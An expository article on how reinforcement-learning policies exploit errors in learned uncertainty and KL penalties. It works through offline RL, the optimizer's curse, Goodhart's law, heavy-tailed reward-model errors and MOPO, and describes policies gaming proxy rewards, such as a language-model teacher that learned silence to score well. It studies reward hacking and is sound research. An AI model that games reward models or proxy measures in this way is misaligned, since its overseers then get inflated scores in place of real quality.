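# How Policies Exploit Errors in Learned Uncertainty Penalties

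## Uncertainty penalties and the policies trained against them

An uncertainty penalty is an amount that a training procedure subtracts from a predicted reward or value wherever the prediction looks unreliable. Researchers use such penalties in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward, when the program learns from a model of its task instead of the task itself. The model might be a learned simulator of a robot or a network that imitates human judgments of a chatbot's answers. Such a model is usually accurate near its training data and can be badly wrong elsewhere, so the penalty is meant to keep the program away from places where the model is wrong. But learned networks also compute the penalty. If it is too small in a place where the model's predictions are far too high, training can lead the program there.

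### States, actions and values

A state describes the situation at one moment. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot often used as a test, the state lists the positions and speeds of the body and its joints. An action is what the program does next, here a set of motor torques. After each action, the environment returns a reward (for HalfCheetah, mostly forward speed) and moves to a new state. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over a run. Most algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

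A value function estimates the return still to come. Its most common form is the Q-function: Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next, and the Bellman update turns that condition into a learning rule:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

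Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that followed, and a′ is the action the current policy would pick in s′. Training moves the network's output for (s, a) toward the right-hand side, called the target. The target contains another output of the same network, so the Q-function is trained partly on its own estimates.

### What a fixed dataset leaves unchecked

In online reinforcement learning, the program acts, sees what happens and corrects its estimates, so wrong guesses do limited harm. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with offline reinforcement learning, where the program has only a fixed record of past behaviour, often from an unknown policy, and cannot interact with the environment. The offline setting suits hospitals and road traffic, where trial and error is dangerous.

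The dataset records s, a, r and s′, but the next action a′ comes from the policy being trained, and the dataset may contain no example of that action in s′. The network's estimate of Q(s′, a′) then goes into the Bellman target with no data to check it.

Suppose the true value of every action is 400, with a reward of 4 per step and γ = 0.99. A correct target is then 4 + 0.99 × 400 = 400. Now suppose the network wrongly estimates 600 for one action that is not in the dataset. If the policy picks that action, the target for the step before becomes 4 + 0.99 × 600 = 598, and the target for the step before that becomes about 596. Ten steps back, the estimate is still about 180 too high, so the error has spread to states and actions that the dataset covers well.

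The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the result with an earlier HalfCheetah experiment. A standard algorithm trained on a fixed dataset improved at first, but its real return fell sharply as training continued. Enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent this drop, even though the drop looks like overfitting. The policy is trained to maximize Q, so if it can produce an unfamiliar action with a wrongly high value, it will learn to do so.

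Learning a simulator first does not remove the problem. The simulator, called a dynamics model, is a network that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. A policy can train on rollouts, which are sequences of steps inside the model, but these can drift into states as well as actions that the dataset lacks. In what Levine and colleagues call model exploitation, the policy reaches states where the model wrongly predicts a path to high return, and then does much worse in the real environment.

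Language-model training has a similar structure. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores new answers, and the language model is the policy trained to raise those scores. The people who made the choices never saw most of the answers the policy writes.

### Subtracting what the model does not know

The standard response is pessimism, which means subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate before comparing them. For example, a record of past plays might show that one slot machine paid 0.60 on average over a thousand plays, with an uncertainty of 0.03, and another paid 0.90 on average over two plays, with an uncertainty of 0.60. The second machine has the higher average, but after subtracting the uncertainties the first scores higher, at 0.57 against 0.30.

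*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses problems of this kind to state what pessimism buys. An algorithm that trusts plain averages can lose as much as the worst estimation error across all options. A pessimistic one loses at most an amount that depends on the uncertainty about the best option. The argument is short. Let R(a) be the true average reward of option a, let L(a) be the estimate minus the penalty, and assume that L(a) never exceeds R(a). Write â for the option with the highest L and a* for the truly best one. Then

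R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*)

The second step holds because â has the highest L. The first step requires L(â) ≤ R(â), so the penalty must cover the error at the option the maximization selects. A penalty that is accurate on average but too small at that option gives no guarantee.

Most practical penalties come from ensemble disagreement. A researcher trains several networks on the same task and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty, assuming that the predictions will be similar where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. In principle, each network should be trained on its own random resample of the dataset. Levine and colleagues note that most work only varies the random starting weights, which gives uncertainty estimates of about the same quality.

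The spread can mix epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more examples, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and does not. For example, ten thousand tosses of a fair coin give a very good estimate of its odds but don't make the next toss any easier to predict. If each simulator in an ensemble outputs a mean prediction and a variance around it, the ensemble's total variance is the mean of those variances plus the variance of the means. The first term is the simulators' estimate of randomness, and the second is their disagreement.

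Only disagreement among ensemble members bears on whether the model is wrong, but published penalties have sometimes mixed it with randomness. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that an ensemble's variance combines the two, and that earlier work interpreted the penalty as measuring one, the other, or both. Accounts differ even on a single method, MOPO (2020), which penalizes simulated rewards. The 2025 paper lists it among methods that penalize randomness, while Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically a measure of missing data.

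### Where the penalty enters

The penalty is λu, where u is the uncertainty and the number λ sets the penalty's strength. A method can subtract it at three points.

The policy trains on the reward r − λu(s, a) instead of r, where u measures how unreliable the simulated step is. Bista gives this as the generic form for learned simulators. Because an action's value includes later rewards, the penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead into the unreliable region. With γ = 0.99, a policy that stays there forever with a penalty of 1 per step loses 100 in value.

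When the penalty is applied to the value target, the Bellman target becomes r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − λu(s′, a′)), where u usually measures disagreement among several Q-functions. This form needs no simulator. *UNIQ* (2026), an offline method, uses a close variant in which the uncertainty depends only on the next state, not on the action taken there.

The policy trains on the score R(x, y) − λu(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y, where R is the reward model's score, u is an uncertainty estimate such as the spread among several reward models, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the models' average score is 8, the spread is 1 and λ is 2, the answer earns 6. The penalty applies once to the whole answer, with no later states for it to propagate through.

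The reward form and the value-target form have the same solution if they use the same u and the policy maximizes the penalized value P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λu(s, a). Substituting the penalized target for Q(s, a) gives P(s, a) = r − λu(s, a) + γP(s′, a′), which is the ordinary Bellman equation with a penalized reward. If the policy maximizes plain Q instead, its immediate choice of action is not penalized, which is why the general recipe in Levine and colleagues subtracts the uncertainty in the policy's own objective. In practice, the two forms differ mostly in the source of u, since errors in a simulator's next state and errors in a Q-function need not occur in the same places.

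### Four ways a penalty can fail

Let e be the amount by which a model overestimates the value of a behaviour. Subtracting the penalty λu leaves an error of e − λu. A policy can exploit the model's error when this remainder is large, but a penalty can also fail in ways that the remainder does not measure.

- A blind spot is a region where the penalty is low although the error is large. Example: five simulators all predict that a robot leaning far forward will keep running when it would really fall, and their disagreement is close to zero.
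- An outweighed penalty is high in the right place but smaller than the overestimate. Example: the model overrates a move by 300 and the penalty takes off 50.
- The penalty measures the wrong error. Example: it charges a robot for walking on loose gravel, where every step lands differently, although the dataset holds thousands of such steps and their average result is well known.
- The policy's training cannot reduce the penalty. Example: the penalty is correctly high on all unfamiliar actions but equally high on each of them, so no small change of action lowers it and training has no direction to follow back to the data.

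Raising λ may fix an outweighed penalty, but it does almost nothing for a blind spot, where the penalty is near zero and stays near zero when multiplied. It makes matters worse when the penalty is on the wrong error. It also does harm wherever the penalty was already adequate, because a pessimistic policy stays out of regions with little data even if their true value is high (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that too much pessimism was among the larger obstacles to better benchmark results.

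### Why caution needs better estimates than curiosity

Reinforcement learning used uncertainty estimates for exploration well before the offline setting became popular, but as a bonus rather than a penalty. An online learner adds a bonus where it is uncertain, which leads it to collect data there. If the bonus is too high, the learner wastes some time in a useless region, but the new data reduce its uncertainty and the bonus shrinks.

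Offline, this does not happen before deployment. Levine and colleagues explain the difference using the set of Q-functions that an algorithm treats as plausible. Exploration only needs this set to include good behaviour, even alongside a lot of bad behaviour. Offline learning needs the set to capture how far the Q-function can be trusted, which they call a much higher bar. A set that is too wide blocks learning, and one that is too narrow lets the policy exploit unfamiliar actions. They used this to explain why uncertainty estimates that worked well for exploration did poorly as penalties, and why methods that held the policy close to the data, or lowered the values of unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty, seemed to do better.

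A common way to keep a policy close to a reference policy is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution over actions diverges from the reference policy's. It needs no estimate of error, but it can restrict the policy more than necessary. Levine and colleagues give the example of data from a policy that acts uniformly at random. Such data cover every action, so an algorithm could safely learn a near-deterministic policy from them, but a strong KL penalty toward the random policy keeps the learned policy close to random.

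They acknowledged that better uncertainty estimates might change the ranking. Ensemble-based penalties later became standard for learned simulators, but their accuracy is still a concern. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes them as the typical choice and says that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse performance and weak generalization.

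### D4RL and its scores

Much of the evidence about these penalties in robot control comes from one benchmark. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, paired fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators for testing the finished policy. Its best-known tasks involve three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and each robot has datasets of different quality:

| Dataset | Source of the data |
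|---|---|
| random | a policy with random, untrained weights |
| medium | a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early |
| medium-replay | everything the learner recorded on its way to the medium level (about 101,000 steps for HalfCheetah) |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert data and data from a weaker policy |

Other tasks include AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, and Adroit, which uses a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

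To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale the average return:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still reports results this way, lists reference returns for HalfCheetah of −280.18 (random) and 12,135 (expert), so a policy with a return of 6,000 scores about 50.6. For the three running robots, the expert is an agent trained online with a standard algorithm, and an offline policy can score above 100. In AntMaze, the expert reference is an estimate of the highest possible score. Each run earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the score is in effect a success rate.

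Fu and colleagues also objected to how people tuned their methods. Trying several values of λ and keeping the one that does best in the simulator uses information that a truly offline learner would not have, so the published score is too optimistic. They set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final evaluation.

Even an accurate score measures only how well the policy performs. A low score could come from any of the four failures, or from a penalty so strong that the policy just copies its data. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing the penalty directly with the model's true error at the states the policy visits and the actions it chooses. This is possible in a simulated benchmark, because the simulator can start from the same state, apply the same action and return the true outcome.

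## Why optimization finds a penalty's errors

Checking a penalty on a thousand ordinary actions can miss the errors that affect training, because training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring actions rather than sampling actions at random. An action can score high because it is good or because the estimates for it are wrong.

### The argument step by step

For an action a, let R(a) be the true reward and u(a) the true uncertainty, meaning the typical size of the reward model's error on actions like a. The networks supply estimates with errors of their own: R(a) + ε(a) for the reward and u(a) + δ(a) for the uncertainty. The penalized score is then

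score(a) = [R(a) − λu(a)] + [ε(a) − λδ(a)]

The first bracket is what the designer wants to maximize, and the second is pure error. The argument has four premises:

1. Training raises the whole score and has no way to separate the two brackets.
2. Both estimates come from limited data, so ε and δ vary from action to action.
3. The policy can choose among many actions, so a few of them will have an unusually large second bracket.
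4. δ is not reliably high where ε is high. If it were, the penalty would grow with the overestimate and cancel it.

The chosen action will therefore tend to have an overstated reward and an understated uncertainty, even if both estimates are right on average. Selecting the action with the highest penalized reward is enough to cause this, so the policy does not need to represent the penalty or contain any strategy for exploiting its errors.

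### A hundred equal actions

Suppose a policy chooses among 100 actions with the same true reward and true uncertainty. Let ε and δ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let λ = 1.

Without a penalty, the policy picks the action with the largest ε. The largest of 100 standard-normal draws averages 2.51, so the reward estimate of the chosen action is about 2.5 too high.

With the penalty, the policy picks the action with the largest ε − δ. This difference has a standard deviation of √2, so its largest value among 100 actions averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. The two errors contribute equally to the spread, so each accounts for half of the 3.55 on average. The chosen action's reward is therefore overstated by about 1.8, and its uncertainty is understated by the same amount. The penalty reduces the reward error from 2.5 to 1.8, but the score that training maximizes is now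 3.55 too high instead of 2.51.

Raising λ to 2 reduces the reward error to 1.1 and increases the uncertainty error to 2.2. The choice then depends mostly on noise in the penalty.

In this example the policy loses nothing by its choice, because all the actions are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies choosing among options tested in experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value from regret, the loss from not picking the best option. It finds that the right correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about. Regret appears in our example if we add one more action that is truly better by 3, has the same true uncertainty, and has exact estimates. The policy misses this action about 13% of the time without a penalty and about 82% of the time with the noisy penalty. A penalty that carries no information about the error can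 be worse than no penalty, because the maximization then also selects for noise in the penalty.

When the penalty is partly informative, the uncertainty estimate tends to be higher where the reward is overestimated. The table gives the average overestimate of the chosen action's reward for different correlations between ε and δ, still with λ = 1.

| Correlation between ε and δ | Best of 100 actions | Best of a million actions |
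|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes less than a third of the error left by an uninformative penalty. Even at 0.9, a search over a million actions finds one overrated by more than one standard deviation.

These correlations are favorable to the penalty because they let it respond to the direction of the error, whereas real uncertainty estimates measure only its size. Suppose the estimate gives the size of each error exactly. If λ is above 1, every overrated action loses more to the penalty than it gained from its error, so the policy picks an action with almost no error. If λ is 0.9, which gives the simplest case of an outweighed penalty, the most overrated action keeps a tenth of the advantage from its error and still scores highest. Its reward is overstated by 2.51, the same as with no penalty.

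### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysis has a version of this argument without a penalty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all truly worth 0 and the estimates have standard-normal errors. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment, the gap between the estimate and the true value, is also 0.85.

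Disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a mistake in that paper's simulation. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed.

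The result does not require normally distributed errors. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, and relates the bias to overfitting. The same bias enters Bellman targets because the policy picks the next action by its estimated value.

Better models do not necessarily help either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows in theory that a model can predict large false benefits for a policy chosen with it, even when all the usual reasons for trusting the estimate hold: the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from random assignment, the model family is correct, and the analyst uses separate samples. The paper also includes a simulation based on matching refugees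 to locations.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior belief about how much the options really differ. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the decision-maker should move each estimate halfway toward the prior average. When the options are truly equal, as in the hundred-action example, the correct adjustment removes all differences between the estimates. But this requires knowing how large the errors are, which is what a learned penalty is meant to estimate.

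### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind such collapses, and each can occur with an uncertainty penalty.

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The hundred actions are an example, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.
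- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A penalty may track a simulator's error well near the dataset and stop doing so far away from it, for example where all members of an ensemble make the same error.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together for some other reason, and acting on the measure breaks the link. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may be better because they are more informative, but a policy that learns to write longer answers need not make them more informative.
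- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The 2022 paper judged its own models too weak for this, and warned that its results might not extend to models that could do it.

The difference between regressional and extremal effects matters most for penalties. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for known noise. In the table above, the correlation stays the same however far the search goes, but in an extremal failure it drops as the search proceeds. A correlation measured on ordinary actions is then weak evidence about the action the search chooses.

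Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing the wrong reward goes from helpful to harmful. They used small artificial environments, such as grids and random transition tables, where they could compute the optimal policy exactly. In each environment they drew a true reward and a series of proxy rewards increasingly far from it, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. This rate depends on how they drew the rewards, so it does not estimate how often the same thing happens in real training.

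Their explanation is geometric. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The points for all possible policies form a many-sided solid, and the return is a linear function on it, so each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving along it from the interior of the solid raises both returns. Once the path reaches a face, it can only slide along that face, and the proxy's best direction there may lower the true return. This loss can occur without any noise, because the proxy is slightly wrong everywhere and the constraints on what a policy can do turn that error into a loss.

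### Whether training can stop in time

One reply is that real training never finds the true maximum. The effect of selection does grow slowly with the number of actions when errors are normally distributed. In the example with λ = 1, picking among 10 actions overstates the reward by 1.1, and picking among a million overstates it by 3.4. A modest search might therefore achieve most of the real improvement before errors dominate.

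Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. It assumes the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule stops training when the gain in proxy return, per unit of movement through the space of policies, falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Past that point, further training would lower the return under some true reward compatible with θ. In their experiments the rule prevented the drop in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

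The rule also requires the angle θ, and if the designer's bound on it is too small, the policy can do as badly as under plain optimization. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from an expensive check of the true reward, such as expert judgment. An offline learner usually has no such check, and without one it can't tell from rising penalized reward whether it has passed the turning point.

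Limiting the search is also harder when a policy trains by gradient. A policy that samples a hundred actions and keeps the best searches only those hundred. Gradient training follows the slope of the score through a continuous space, so it can reach an isolated error that random sampling would almost never hit.

### Whether the penalty tracks error well enough

There is evidence that penalties do track error. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, which otherwise criticizes inaccurate penalties, states that prediction error on out-of-distribution inputs typically correlates highly with the kind of uncertainty that comes from missing data. Penalties probably work as often as they do because most unfamiliar actions are both badly predicted and visibly uncertain, so a strong enough penalty rules them out.

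A correlation is still weaker than what the guarantees require. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition for learned simulators, which is that the penalty must be at least as large as the error in the Bellman target at every state and action. If it is, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would expect to collect. The paper makes the penalty proportional to estimated uncertainty only inside the region its method classifies as familiar. Outside that region, the penalty is the largest value that any state could have, which covers any possible error. This limits what the policy can gain from a faulty uncertainty estimate far from the data, but the protection depends on the test for what counts as familiar. That test is also learned, so optimization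 could find its errors in the same way.

The argument therefore does not show that every penalty fails, but a researcher can only measure a penalty's accuracy at the selected actions after training against it. (A score that the policy never trains against faces less selection.)

### KL penalties and rare, extreme rewards

A KL penalty seems to avoid the problem, since it needs no estimate of error. For a policy π and a reference π₀, the divergence is

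KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. In language-model training, x is a whole answer, π₀ is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and training maximizes the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the penalty's strength.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks when this is enough. It splits the reward model's score into true quality V and an error X, and shows that the answer depends on how X behaves at its extremes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The paper first shows that if the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

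For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the reference policy has an error above t is 1/t², so an error above 1,000 turns up once in a million answers. A policy that writes answers with errors that large 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.08 nats. If it instead writes answers with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, it still gains at least 10, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.001 nats. By comparison, raising the average of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by 10 requires a KL divergence of 50 nats. The policy's other answers are unchanged, so true quality stays about the same.

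The same paper finds that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines the outcome of over-optimization, including whether it is useless or harmful.

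Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, give heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The distributions mostly looked normal, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so unlikely under the chat model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find a worse case.

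They do not conclude that ordinary training is safe, because their positive result requires the reward model's errors to be independent of true quality, and they say real reward models seem to violate this. Light tails alone are not enough. In their counterexample, the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level, but the highest scores go to those middling answers, so more optimization does not keep improving quality. They think such dependence may explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality fell under heavy optimization even though reward models look light-tailed.

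They acknowledge that policies with high reward and almost no KL are only one family among many good solutions, and that training may well find others. A bounded or light-tailed reward function rules out the catastrophic case but introduces a new error where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

When a policy has both an uncertainty penalty and a KL penalty, how well the KL penalty limits exploitation depends on the tail of the error left after the uncertainty penalty, e − λu. Subtracting uncertainty thins that tail if the uncertainty penalty is high on the rare answers with extreme errors. If it is low on those answers, the same extreme errors remain for the KL penalty to limit.

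### When the reference policy is itself learned

Kwa and colleagues take the reference policy as given. But a language model's reference policy imitates human writing, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy's closeness to an imitation guarantees little about its closeness to the people being imitated.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitation gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the divergence from person to imitation is about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitation has a KL penalty of zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes. Reinforcement learning can then raise the probability of that action if doing so increases reward.

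The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person, giving shorter programs more weight. For any simply described event that has never happened before, each hypothesis about how the person behaves has a counterpart that agrees with it until the event and then switches to maximizing the reward. The data so far fit both equally well, so the imitator must keep some weight on the counterpart. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the counterpart has at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight, and a policy that follows it incurs a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

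No real system is such an imitator, so they ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher talking with a student, and it was rewarded for how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but it no longer mattered once the policy found a strategy with high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. They replaced it with a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

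With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 out of 1, and once both sides have fallen silent, continued silence adds little KL because the reference model also predicts more silence. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns. With 10 nats, it also learned to stay silent, but less completely. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 89% of pairs and to the 10-nat one in 85%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower KL per token, but silence was no rarer, and with 20 nats it was more frequent.

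A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep answering with silence even that often, so the policy probably diverged more from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment shows a policy steering an imitation toward simple behaviour that people rarely show, but they acknowledge that it does not test their further claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple, and that the ideal imitator in their theorem is unrealistic.

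Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with a pessimistic reference policy. It considers all the hypotheses about the person that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true description of the person is among them, a policy that stays within a KL budget of this reference also stays within that budget of the person. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a real language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

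## MOPO: penalizing disagreement among learned simulators

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) trains a policy inside a learned simulator and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from every simulated reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) built it on MBPO, an earlier method that trains a policy on short simulated rollouts and corrects the simulator by collecting new data. That correction is unavailable offline, but unmodified MBPO still beat a standard simulator-free algorithm on two offline tasks, so the team kept its structure and added the penalty.

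The published version of MOPO penalizes the largest spread that any single simulator predicts around its own forecast. The paper tests disagreement between simulators only as a variant in a comparison experiment. This is why accounts of MOPO differ on whether its penalty measures randomness or missing data.

### The training procedure

MOPO first trains seven networks on the dataset. Each outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward, so it predicts both an outcome and a spread around it. The five networks that predict best on 1,000 held-out transitions become the simulators. Training then repeats this loop:

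1. Pick a random state from the dataset.
2. Let the policy choose an action, and let one of the five simulators, picked at random, draw the next state and reward.
3. Subtract λu(s, a) from the reward, where u(s, a) is the largest predicted spread among all seven networks. (The spread of one network combines the standard deviations of all its outputs into a single number.)
4. Continue from the new state for h steps, where h is 1 or 5 on the D4RL running tasks, and store the results.
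5. Update the policy and its Q-functions on batches that are 5% real transitions and 95% simulated ones.

For example, if the seven networks predict spreads of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, then u is 0.9, and with λ = 1 a predicted reward of 4 becomes 3.1. Short rollouts from real states limit how far simulator errors build up.

### The lower bound

The theory behind MOPO starts from an exact expression for how wrong a simulated return is. Let V(s) be the true value of state s under a policy π, and define

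G(s, a) = (average V of the simulator's next state) − (average V of the real next state)

If the simulator predicts that a robot keeps running when it would really fall, G is large and positive. Now imagine running the policy for j steps in the simulator and continuing in the real environment. Raising j by one replaces a real step with a simulated one and changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average G at that step. Adding up these changes gives

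simulated return − true return = γ × Σ γ^t × (average G at step t)

where the averages are over simulated rollouts. If the penalty at every step is at least γG, the penalized return cannot exceed the true return.

Computing G requires knowing V, so Yu and colleagues bound G instead. They assume |G(s, a)| ≤ c × d(s, a), where d is a distance between the simulator's prediction and the real dynamics, and c depends on how large V can get. They call an uncertainty estimate u admissible if u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) for every state and action. If u is admissible and λ = γc, every policy's penalized return is a lower bound on its true return.

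A guarantee for the trained policy follows in a few steps. Write π̂ for the policy that maximizes the penalized return, and U(π) for the discounted sum of u along the simulated rollouts of π. Then for any other policy π,

true(π̂) ≥ penalized(π̂) ≥ penalized(π) = simulated(π) − λU(π) ≥ true(π) − 2λU(π)

The second step holds because π̂ is the maximizer, and the other two inequalities use admissibility. If λ is 1 and an excellent policy has a total uncertainty of 30, the return of MOPO's policy is at most 60 lower. MOPO therefore allows a policy to leave the data when the gain is worth the risk, unlike methods that keep it close to the data.

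### Where the guarantee stops

The first inequality relies on u bounding the simulator's error wherever π̂ goes, and training chooses π̂ by its penalized return. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their largest-spread estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They tune λ, and advise a larger value if u underestimates the error and a smaller one if u overestimates it.

The constants in the theorem are also far from usable. Yu and colleagues prefer to measure d by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, because the bound then only requires bounded rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, so λ is 99. If the simulator is wrong by a distance of 0.01 at every step, the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost the largest possible reward. In the benchmark robots, the next state is exactly determined,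 but the simulator predicts a normal distribution, which gives any single point zero probability. The total variation distance is therefore 1 everywhere, however accurate the simulator is. The alternative, measuring d by how far the predicted state lies from the real one, requires a limit on how sharply value changes between nearby states, which Yu and colleagues describe as generally impossible to verify.

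Suppose an action would tip the real robot into a state worth 100, but the simulator predicts a state worth 400. G is 300, so after discounting, the action's value is overestimated by 297. If the largest predicted spread is 0.5 and λ is 5, the penalty removes only 2.5, leaving an overestimate of 294.5. The Q-function learns this inflated value from simulated transitions and passes it back to earlier states. The policy then shifts toward the action, so it appears more often in later rollouts.

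Raising λ would not help much, because cancelling this error would take a λ of 594. The penalty on an ordinary step with a spread of 0.1 would then be 59, against a reward of perhaps 4.

The predicted spread can easily be too small where the dataset has no examples. Each network learns its spread from its prediction errors on the dataset, so training does not force the spread to grow elsewhere. Taking the largest of the seven spreads helps only if at least one network happens to predict a large one there.

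### What the penalty did in MOPO's own experiments

MOPO scored higher than unpenalized MBPO on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and a policy that imitated the data scored 111.9.

Yu and colleagues also built two tasks that require behavior outside the dataset. In one, HalfCheetah must jump while running, although the dataset contains only running. In the other, a four-legged robot must run at an angle of 30 degrees to the direction in its data. They compared several penalties, including the simulator's true error, which is not available in real offline learning.

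| Penalty | HalfCheetah, jumping | Four-legged robot, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | −981 | 19 |
| Disagreement among simulators | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True simulator error | 3,819 | not available |

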